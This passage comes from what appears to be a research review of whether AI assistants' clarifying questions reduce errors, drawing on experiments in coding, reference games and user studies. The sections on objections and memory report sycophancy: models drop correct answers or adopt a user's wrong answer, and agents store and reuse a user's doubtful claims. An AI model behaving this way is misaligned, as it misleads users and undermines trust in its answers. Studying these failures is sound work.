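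Ji and colleagues would require confirmation only for commands that are broad or hard to undo, and have the operating system enforce it in the riskiest cases. This would compensate for the agents' failure to take the stakes into account. But whether a permission request reveals a misunderstanding depends on its wording. A worker will probably approve "Delete 40 old reports?" however the assistant has interpreted "old", whereas a list of the 40 files would make a mistake easier to notice.

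## Whether the answers reduce errors in the finished work

Showing a worker the 40 files it plans to delete is useful only if the worker's reply changes what happens to them. Researchers usually test this by giving an agent the same task under three conditions: with full instructions, with some details removed, and with those details removed but questions allowed. The gap between the first two scores is what the missing details cost. The questions are worth whatever part of that gap they close:

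share recovered = (score with questions − score without) / (score with full instructions − score without)

### A worked case from software repair

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, started from 500 real problem reports on open-source software. GPT-5 rewrote each report to leave out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the steps that reproduce the bug. Before a coding agent began work, a separate model could put one batch of questions to a simulated user, which was also GPT-5 and had the full report. The agent succeeded only if its repair passed all the project's tests. These are the results on 250 reports:

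| Who asked the questions | Average number | Success | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

The missing details lowered the success rate by 41.6 − 22.4 = 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or 75 percent. The paper's headline figure of 88 percent is CLARITI's success rate divided by the rate with the full report. An agent that asked nothing would score 54 percent on that measure. CLARITI succeeded on only three more of the 250 reports than GPT-5, so the two did about equally well. CLARITI's advantage is that it asked two fewer questions.

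Three quarters is a good result for three questions, but *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports an even better one, also on coding tasks. Its team of agents, built to ask when uncertain, did better than a single agent, which solved 61.2 percent of the tasks. The team also closed the gap with agents that had full instructions.

### Which facts matter, and which ones users know

To find out which omissions did the most damage, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran 700 of the shortened reports without any questions. They calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among the things that contributed to it. Information about the error ranked first (0.183), followed by details of how to carry out the repair (0.098) and the software's version and settings. A description of what the software should do instead ranked fifth of the six kinds of information (0.057). An error message often includes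 the name of the file where the program failed, so the agent has less code to search. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

The paper also argues that people most often leave out facts that matter less. This is hard to assess because the paper's table shows information about the error missing from 65 percent of badly specified reports, while its text gives that figure for the expected behaviour.

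A question about an important fact is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. The researchers called a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could copy or look up, such as an error message or the Python version, while unanswerable ones were about the program's internals, such as the order in which its hidden components run. By this standard, only about 37 percent of the questions from GPT-5 and from CLARITI were answerable, though a real user may know things the full report left out.

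As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the proportion of answerable questions fell. The paper attributes the levelling off to poor questions filling the agent's instructions with irrelevant material, and concludes that unanswerable questions do active harm. Its main evidence is a version of CLARITI trained without a reward for answerable questions, which succeeded only 24.4 percent of the time, barely more often than when no questions were asked.

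But 34.1 percent of that version's questions were answerable, almost the same as GPT-5 nano's 33.9 percent, and GPT-5 nano had a success rate of 29.6 percent. An early version of CLARITI asked a higher proportion of answerable questions, 38.2 percent, and had a success rate of 24.2 percent. Something other than answerability, at least as the paper measures it, must explain much of the difference in success rates. The practical advice still seems right. For one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only for information it already had, while CLARITI asked nothing.

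### When the agent has to notice the gap itself

In that experiment, a model whose only job was to ask questions did so before the work began. The agents in *AM-Bench* had to decide for themselves whether to ask, and they got no reply when they did. The researchers estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result with full instructions. The success rate with full instructions was 76.5 percent.

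| What was missing | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| A constraint | 0% | 3.2% | 4% |

These estimates are generous, since they assume every question gets a complete answer and the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start. Even so, answers would prevent almost none of the errors caused by missing constraints, because agents can finish the job without knowing the constraints and so rarely asked about them.

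With answers, agents given a vague goal also did worse than agents given no goal. They succeeded an estimated 31.6 percent of the time, up from 25.0 percent without answers but 5 points below the estimate for agents with no goal. An agent with a vague goal can pick a meaning and proceed without asking, while an agent with no goal can do little except ask.

### When the user doesn't know either

The simulated users in the studies so far had all the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with users who lacked some of it. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so retrying it would usually charge the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent can't learn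 it by asking them what they want.

The researchers built 64 tasks like this in software and research. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments, and the opening instruction covered at most two of them. After each failed attempt, the user described a problem they had run into, such as a double charge, and sent a new instruction. Agents got up to four attempts. The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 points lower on their first attempt than with complete instructions.

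| Model | First attempt | After four attempts | With complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |

Feedback therefore recovered between 30 percent (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 71 percent (Kimi-K3) of the loss. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because agents with complete instructions had only one attempt. The agents could also ask the user questions, but these figures don't separate the effect of questions from that of complaints.

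The strongest models fixed 45 percent of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15 percent on the attempt after that. They didn't fix the other 40 percent in either attempt, although they met 84 percent of those requirements when the instructions spelled them out. The most common failure was to fix the case the user complained about without finding the rule behind it. Similarly, an office assistant might restore the one report a worker misses but keep deleting others of the same kind.

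Real requests often have gaps like this. In 100 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents, 56 percent of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Users added useful requirements later, and the agent could have worked out 52 percent of these from the project itself. An agent should therefore check the project before asking the user, and checking does help. When Liu and colleagues told models to treat the instruction as evidence instead of following it literally, the first attempt met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements.

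### How late an answer can come

An agent may not discover a gap until it is halfway through a task. To measure what an answer is worth by then, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it at set points, whether or not the agent had asked. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had made the tasks for *LHAW* by removing details from complete ones. The percentages show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

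| Task and missing detail | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Using online tools: data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code: goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code: data source | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Repairing code: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

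In the tool tasks, telling the agent its goal early recovered nearly all the loss, and telling it late recovered nothing. According to the paper's summary, this holds for every kind of missing detail, and an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer. The paper's code repair results contradict that, since even an answer at the 90 percent mark was better than none.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit. If V(0) is the value of an answer at the start and C(t) is the share of the work by time t that depended on the missing detail, then

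V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The limit assumes that an agent can't undo what it has done. Code can be rewritten, which may be why late answers kept more of their value in coding tasks. Some of the repair tasks were also so short that all five answers arrived at the first action, which makes the decline look flatter than it is. The samples are also small, with most rows in the table based on 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. Agents that received the data source early did better than agents with full instructions, probably by chance.

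The paper also concludes that no current model asks at the best time. When models could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50 percent. In the tool tasks, that would be too late to ask about the goal, but these models were doing a third kind of task, simulated office work, where supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point. It is therefore hard to say that they lost much by waiting.

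When the task is to delete files, the worker's answer can be fully useful until the assistant deletes the first one. After that, the answer can't help with files already deleted unless they can be restored from a recycle bin.

### Answering several readings at once

A model can answer every likely meaning of a request without waiting for the user to clarify. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list up to five readings of a request with an answer to each. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it would write one database query that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to thrillers.

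They compared the list with asking an open question. The same model wrote the question, a larger model wrote every reply a user might give, and the first model answered each reply. The list covered all valid readings for 74.1 percent of ambiguous database requests, compared with 63.4 percent for the open question. For ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the figures were 61.0 and 55.3 percent.

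This comparison favours the list, because the researchers had trained the model to write lists but not to ask questions. Covering every reading is also more than any one user needs. The average share of readings covered is closer to the chance that a particular user gets the right answer. On that measure, the list's lead on database requests shrinks from 11 points to 6 (82.4 against 76.2 percent).

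Listing possible readings can introduce wrong answers even when the request is clear. For unambiguous questions about a passage, only 41 percent of the answers the model gave were right, because it kept adding unnecessary readings. Prompting larger models to list the readings wasn't enough to produce good lists. GPT-5.4, prompted this way and set to its highest level of reasoning, covered all the readings for only 16 percent of the ambiguous database requests.

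Before deleting files, an assistant could show the worker the list it would delete under each reading of "old". Saparina and Lapata suggest a similar use, presenting the readings as a multiple-choice question. The worker would probably find it easier to compare two lists than to define "old". But if the worker means closed projects and neither list reflects that, the worker still has to notice what is missing.

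### Why conversation can make results worse

Questions spread a request over several messages, and models handle that badly. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal no more than one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours. It should then change its answer to five, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

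Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95.1 percent of their performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to lower performance in the two models tested for this. The models' best attempts were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

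Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on what they had written. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Models that reason at length before replying did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

None of this shows that answers are harmful. The comparison is with a user who explains everything at the start, but an assistant deciding whether to ask has only the vague request. Nobody can solve Jay's problem without knowing how fast he makes snowballs. The results do mean that a fact often helps less when the user supplies it in conversation than when it is in the original request. This may help explain why the software experiment went well, since the agent received all the answers before writing any code.

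Repeating the facts helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they arrived piece by piece. Its score rose to 65.3 when each message repeated everything so far, and to 76.6 when one final message restated it all, which recovered about half the loss.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require several facts. The loss was 17 percent when models relied on memory and 11.7 percent when they could search documents. The scoring was lenient because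 it counted each model's best answer from any point in the conversation.

Training can recover most of the performance that models lose when instructions arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a self-training method that recovered 75 to 100 percent of this loss, though the smallest model became worse at handling complete instructions.

The simulated users may also have made the results worse than necessary. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that these users never correct a model's mistaken assumption, and reports that rewriting the user's messages to suit the model recovers much of the loss. A real person who reads "three hours" might reply that the model has forgotten the melting. But Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user has always supplied everything needed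 by the end.

Laban's team advises people whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model summarise all their requests, then start a new conversation from the summary. An assistant could do this routinely by writing up the worker's answers as one complete instruction and starting work from that.

### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all these results come from simulated users, and most of them had a written statement of exactly what they wanted. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes requests with several valid meanings from requests that lack something the task requires. The experiments cover both types, but not cases where a worker thinks a word like "superseded" is clear and the assistant also treats it as clear but interprets it differently.

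The usual method would hide such a difference even if it were there. Suppose a worker's full instruction is to delete the superseded drafts, and the assistant handles 80 of 100 files correctly. It gets the other 20 wrong because it counts any draft with a later save as superseded, while the worker waits for a manager's sign-off. With the word "superseded" removed, it gets 50 files right, and after asking a question it gets 75 right. The formula gives

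(75 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 83 percent

This apparent success leaves out the 20 files on which the two concepts differ, because the assistant gets them wrong even with full instructions. In the software experiment, 58.4 percent of the repairs failed with the full report. Many of those failures probably happened because the problems were hard, but the experiment can't show which, if any, came from reading the report differently from its writer.

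A simulated user may also share the model's understanding of words. In the same experiment, GPT-5 shortened the reports, played the user and, in one condition, asked the questions. Two copies of one model are unlikely to disagree about what "superseded" means, whereas Marti and colleagues found that people differ even in what they mean by the names of common animals. The users in Liu and colleagues' tasks are more realistic because they can be wrong about what they need. But the project still determines the right answer in advance, so these tasks don't cover people who haven't decided what they want.

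Most of the evidence from real people measures something other than the finished work. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, built a coding assistant that asks about unclear requests. People who compared its final answers with those of an ordinary assistant preferred its answers in 78 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the criterion. But an AI model had invented the test requests, so the judges had no intention of their own for the assistant to misunderstand, and their preferences don't show whether the code works. The answers also came from a model with only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

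The larger studies of real people have similar gaps. The 201 people who wrote documents with a model trained to collaborate were more satisfied and finished sooner, but this doesn't show that their documents contained fewer misunderstandings. In the GATE study of 388 people, the model predicted their judgments but didn't carry out any work.

In a direct test, people would bring their own tasks, and a randomly chosen half would get an assistant that asks questions. Everyone would then judge each case in the result, such as each file in the worker's folder. Some cases should involve words that reasonable people apply differently, because a shared list of facts won't settle those cases.

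## Whether people and models come to share meanings, and whether corrections hold

Two people who keep referring to the same thing usually settle on a way to describe it, as the students in the tangram game did with "the ice skater". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement a conceptual pact. If people could form such pacts with AI models, a worker and an assistant who had once agreed on what "superseded" means could keep using the word without further misunderstanding.

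Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested this with pictures of baskets. (An LVLM, or large vision-language model, handles images as well as text.) In each pair, a director saw 12 baskets in a fixed order. A matcher saw the same baskets mixed with a few extras and had to put the right ones in the director's order. The two could type to each other as much as they liked. Eighty-nine pairs finished all four rounds, which used the same baskets in a new order each time. The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

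The researchers measured accuracy as the percentage of baskets in the right place, and effort as the number of words and turns. To find out whether partners were settling on descriptions, they also compared each description of a basket with the one from the round before:

overlap = content words repeated from the previous round / all content words in the new description

If a director says "grey rabbit with red eyes" in one round and "red eyes" in the next, the overlap is 1, because both words appeared in the earlier description. When partners form a pact, their descriptions should get shorter while the overlap stays high. One pair of people ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent".

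| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| AI | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Human | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (could be chance) |

Human pairs finished with accuracy above 90 percent. When an AI described and a person matched, accuracy fell at a rate that, if steady, would bring it to about 40 percent by the last round. Pairs in which a person described and an AI matched used far more words and turns than any others.

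In one conversation, the AI director described a rounded, bucket-like basket with a thin band under the rim. The matcher replied that two baskets fitted and asked for more detail, then found the right one. In the second round, the AI gave almost the same description, and the matcher had to ask where the band was, whether it had a zigzag pattern and whether the basket had light rings. In the third round, the AI described a different basket, one with a cat's face, which led the matcher to make an error. In the fourth, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. By contrast, two people who had struggled with the same pair of baskets called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time".

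In the first two rounds of that conversation, the partners seem to have failed to form a pact, since they had to do the same work twice. The mistakes in the last two rounds came instead from the AI losing track of which basket came next. According to Zeng and colleagues, both problems lowered accuracy, so the 15-point fall overstates how far the partners' meanings diverged.

GPT-5.2 also ran without extended reasoning, because Zeng and colleagues wanted it to reply at a conversational pace. When they later tried three higher reasoning settings with pairs of AIs, accuracy in the last round was 92 to 100 percent, compared with 77 percent without reasoning. They see no sign of common ground in these runs, since accuracy didn't rise steadily and the messages stayed long, but scores that high had little room to rise. They ran each setting at most twice and never with a human partner, so nobody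 knows how much reasoning would have helped the mixed pairs.

### Why two copies of a model understand each other

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangram figures and GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning. Partners swapped roles after every description, and each figure came up five times. The matcher couldn't reply to the description, only pick a figure, and then both partners saw whether it was the right one.

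| Pair | Accuracy, first ten figures | Accuracy, last ten | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

The mixed pairs improved here, so they learned something, but they still finished more than 20 points behind the others. The two copies of GPT-5 started almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so they evidently had to learn to understand each other from the feedback.

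When people described the figures to each other, 68 percent of their descriptions were comparisons such as "the ice skater". When copies of GPT-5 described them to each other, 5 percent were comparisons, and the rest mostly listed shapes and angles. In most pairings, directors reused more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did not do this when its partner was a person.

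Both habits seemed easy to change, so Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 in a new prompt to use comparisons and keep shortening them. Its messages became as short as people's, and it began to reuse wording that had worked. Accuracy in the mixed pairs rose slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues think partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways from the start. This would also explain why different models did badly together in the basket game, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63 percent. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 sees the figures poorly, or at least differently. If so, the results are weak evidence about words like "superseded", which involve no pictures.

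In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026), Wang, Mishra and colleagues looked more closely at how copies of GPT-5 succeed together. They adapted a game in which one partner identifies one of 20 tangram pieces, and compared 45 AI pairs with transcripts from 42 human pairs. The AI pairs succeeded in 95 percent of rounds and the human pairs in nearly all of them. People took 3.9 turns to find a piece in their first 20 rounds, and 2.6 on average over the whole session. The AI pairs took about two turns throughout, but used about 59 words per turn, compared with 7 for people. For example, people said "the batman", while GPT-5 described a lime-green crown with three prongs on a low rectangle with a notch.

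Two speakers who describe the same shape will share some words even if they have never met. To allow for this, the researchers built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs describing the same shape at a similar stage of the game. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times as high for real partners as for artificial ones. Among AIs, an average of 97.9 percent of turns contained a shared expression for real partners, compared with 98.2 percent for artificial ones. The AIs' shared wording therefore seems to come from describing shapes in the same way rather than from agreement between partners.

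That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a 59-word turn will nearly always contain a shared expression, whether or not the partners have a pact. Better evidence is that people shortened their descriptions the second time they referred to a shape, while the AIs hardly did. But a session ended as soon as an AI gave away the answer, so the AIs referred to each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, and had fewer chances to develop a shorthand.

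Wang and colleagues didn't pair people with AIs, but their results suggest that partners don't need a pact if they spell everything out and interpret the wording in the same way. For example, an assistant could write "drafts whose final version a manager has signed off" every time instead of giving "superseded" a private meaning. Developers can also train models to use shorter shared expressions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a method that uses examples of people doing this. The method improved models' behaviour in new settings, though not to a human level.

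### What a shared view of the work adds

In the basket game, the director knew what was happening only from what the matcher said. Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft tested what changes when whoever gives the instructions can see the work. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1. A Helper, who could see a pattern of four pieces, told a Worker how to build it from a set of 24 similar pieces. People played the Helper in some pairs and the Worker in others. Every puzzle used the same four pieces in a different arrangement. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board after each move.

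Pairs with a shared view got significantly more puzzles exactly right. Neither group became more accurate with practice, but each had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. GPT-4.1 is also older than the models in the other matching games.

In earlier experiments, people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by asking and checking more. The pairs in this study instead clarified and corrected less often when they had no shared view. In one of these conversations, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece.

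People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by the numbers in its own software, such as "ID 18", and some people adopted the numbers even though they had to remember them. In the basket game, a human director started mentioning a rabbit-shaped basket's feet after the AI matcher asked whether it had any. By the last round, the director had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the AI put "red eyes" back in when it confirmed. The director had learned how to talk to the model, which is useful, but the two had not settled on a description together.

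For a worker and an assistant, the nearest thing to a shared view is the list of files the assistant plans to delete.

### What happens when a user objects

Catching a model's mistake helps only if the model responds well to the objection. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 maths word problems. About half had no answer because the question was faulty or incomplete. After each reply, a scripted user objected in one of three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

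These are the results for problems that did have an answer. The ranges cover the three objections.

| Model | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

The models that held on to right answers mostly held on to wrong ones too. Claude's correction rate rests on only about 50 wrong answers. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes, but it made few to begin with and gave up many right answers. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get about 950 right at first. If the user then asked "Are you sure?" every time, it would abandon about 410 of those and fix about 33 of the other 50. (The paper also gives DeepSeek's average accuracy after an objection as 37 percent, which is too low to fit these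 rates, so the exact figures need some caution.)

The problems without an answer are more like an underspecified instruction, since a good reply to either has to point out that something is wrong. All five models gave an unsuitable answer to more than half of these problems. When the user asked Claude whether it was sure, it withdrew between 34 and 46 percent of these answers. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude withdrew only 13 percent and gave a new wrong answer 39 percent of the time. Across all the unanswerable problems, it answered 36 1,127 times. The suggestion had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

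Claude's behaviour looks like sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users to please them. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, since people often rate a reply higher when it agrees with them. Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that this kind of training also makes models answer questions they should decline. But sycophancy doesn't explain all the results. DeepSeek gave up 43 percent of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and only 31 percent after "Shouldn't it be 36?" A model that tends to agree with users should have given up more of them after the definite suggestion. DeepSeek's answers may have been unstable, so that any request to try again produced a different one.

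Agreeing with the user is also less of a fault when the dispute is about what the user means. The answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the user, but if a worker says that "old" means reports on closed projects, the assistant should accept it. Sycophancy does harm when the worker is wrong about a fact, such as whether a newer version of a file exists. It can also do harm when the worker is only guessing at what went wrong and the assistant treats the guess as an instruction.

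The scripted users in Lachenmaier and colleagues' experiment never gave the right answer or a reason for their doubt, so they objected without correcting anything. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models nearly perfect feedback on their wrong answers. The models still failed to use all of it, and this resistance, not flaws in the feedback, caused most of the remaining errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted faults in replies and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed the fault 95.6 percent of the time when it saw the user's complaint and 86.3 percent when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 percent. The large model could find most of these faults by itself, so the complaint added little. A misunderstanding of "superseded" would probably be harder to find, because nothing in the reply looks wrong.

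### Does a correction carry over?

A worker who has explained "superseded" once will expect the assistant to get it right in the next folder. *After the Fix* (2026) examines whether a correction the user has accepted improves how the assistant handles a new case, or whether the user has to explain the meaning again.

In one puzzle conversation, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece with horizontal lines by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model again placed the same piece the wrong way round, and the person repeated the instruction word for word. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting. It could also be a disagreement about how far the correction extends, since "rotate this piece" might apply to one puzzle or to all of them. Liu and colleagues' coding agents similarly fixed the case a user complained about but missed the rule behind it.

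Researchers have partly measured whether corrections hold. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which a notice explicitly corrects information partway through, but it doesn't test memory across sessions. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers users who change a request during a conversation, and tries having the model list the conditions that still apply before it answers. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents repeated the same tasks they had previously failed, three more times each. Agents that simply retried solved 9.7 percent of the 185 tasks on all three occasions. Agents that worked out a lesson from each mistake and saved it solved 18.9 percent, but they still failed most of the tasks at least once. The agents worked out the lessons themselves, so the study doesn't show how well they would keep a lesson from a user.

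Between sessions, a model keeps only what its software stores. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier conversations as if the model could still read them. Many newer agents write notes for themselves, and these can preserve a user's mistakes as well as corrections. In Mao, Zhao and colleagues' *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user tells an agent that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this. In a new conversation, someone asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

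Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks like this with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. The agents relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of later conversations when they had saved it and 35.6 percent when they hadn't. Models that save more might also be more inclined to agree, but the gap was still 25 points when comparing runs of the same model in the same program. Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the rate of relying on the claim fell from 71 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Even among the newest models, the rate was more than twice as high when the claim had been saved.

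The researchers then tried to undo the damage, using one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the percentages of later conversations on the same subject in which the agent still relied on the claim:

| What the user did first | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to correct or delete its note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
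| Told the agent to treat all its notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The differences are small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23 percent of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. Asking the agent to change the note worked about twice as well as taking the claim back. Even after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims remained somewhere in the notes, perhaps because a corrected note often still mentions the old claim. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) also found that errors persist mainly through what a model has stored. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the questions and feedback that the error had affected, and repairing both removed nearly all of the error.

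A valid correction would presumably have to be saved in the same notes, so its wording may matter. Hermes-Agent saved 57 percent of the claims that users presented as a method for future tasks and 23 percent of those they presented as opinions. For OpenClaw, the figures were 77 and 7 percent. An assistant would therefore probably save a worker's instruction to "from now on, keep any draft without a manager's sign-off" more often than a remark that it had deleted too much. This is a guess, because Mao and colleagues tested doubtful claims, not corrections.

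Saving a correction in notes can also lead an agent to use it where it doesn't apply. When the later conversation was about a different subject, agents relied on the claim 43 percent of the time if they had saved it, compared with 18 percent if they hadn't. For example, an assistant that has learned to keep one worker's unsigned drafts might start keeping drafts that a colleague wants deleted.

Two other projects study corrections directly, both with simulated users. In *TellOnce* (2026), users with set preferences correct an agent during one group of tasks, and the researchers then test the agent on new tasks without further corrections. In *LiveAsset* (2026), agents also learn from users' corrections. This is the right kind of test, but there is still no direct evidence from real people. None of these studies had people correct a model's idea of what they meant and then checked, in a later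 session, whether the model applied the correction to new cases, but only where it should.

The position paper *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) calls agents that treat memory as private storage "sycophantic in the moment and amnesic to commitments over time". It proposes that agents keep a separate record of what both sides have agreed, and add an entry only after the other side has accepted it. For example, the assistant might propose the entry "superseded: a manager has signed off the final version" and save it once the worker agrees. The worker could then see what the assistant had learned and change it later, though the record may also need an entry defining "signed off".

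## Whether people can tell that a misunderstanding remains

A worker who approves the entry "superseded: a manager has signed off the final version" will probably assume the assistant can now identify which drafts to delete. If it can't, the worker has to notice, but the conversation that produced the entry may make them less likely to. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York.

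Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference left to the participant. Someone buying a smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week but could choose whether to install it themselves. For half the participants, the assistant asked about their preferences in two of the three parts before answering. For the other half, it answered immediately, and the software picked the preferences at random.

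The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. Everyone received one answer that met every requirement and two that each failed one requirement. For example, a faulty answer might recommend a lock that people could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen beside the chat, so people could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

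| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (could be chance) |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
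| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The average reviewing times include some very slow readers. With less weight given to those readers, the researchers' statistical model estimates that reviewing time fell by 23 percent. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied, but they didn't trust the assistant more in general. They seem to have felt that this particular task needed less attention.

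People accepted 60 percent of the faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere. Each fault appeared equally often in both positions, so the difference doesn't come from some faults being easier to spot. People who got no questions accepted 39 percent, so most of the extra acceptance came from the parts the assistant had asked about. An office assistant that asks whether to delete reports permanently or move them to a recycle bin may similarly get less scrutiny of which reports it picked.

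Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may feel that answering a question settles that part of the task, or the model's answer may look like a good fit because it matches the preference they stated. The experiment can't separate these, because whenever the model asked a question, its answer also matched the person's preference. Giving another group answers based on a saved profile, without asking them questions, could show how much personal fit matters by itself.

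### Less checking against better answers

These results don't show that questions made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. With questions, they were more willing to accept both kinds of answer, and some of this increase was sensible because the answers suited them better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 percent.

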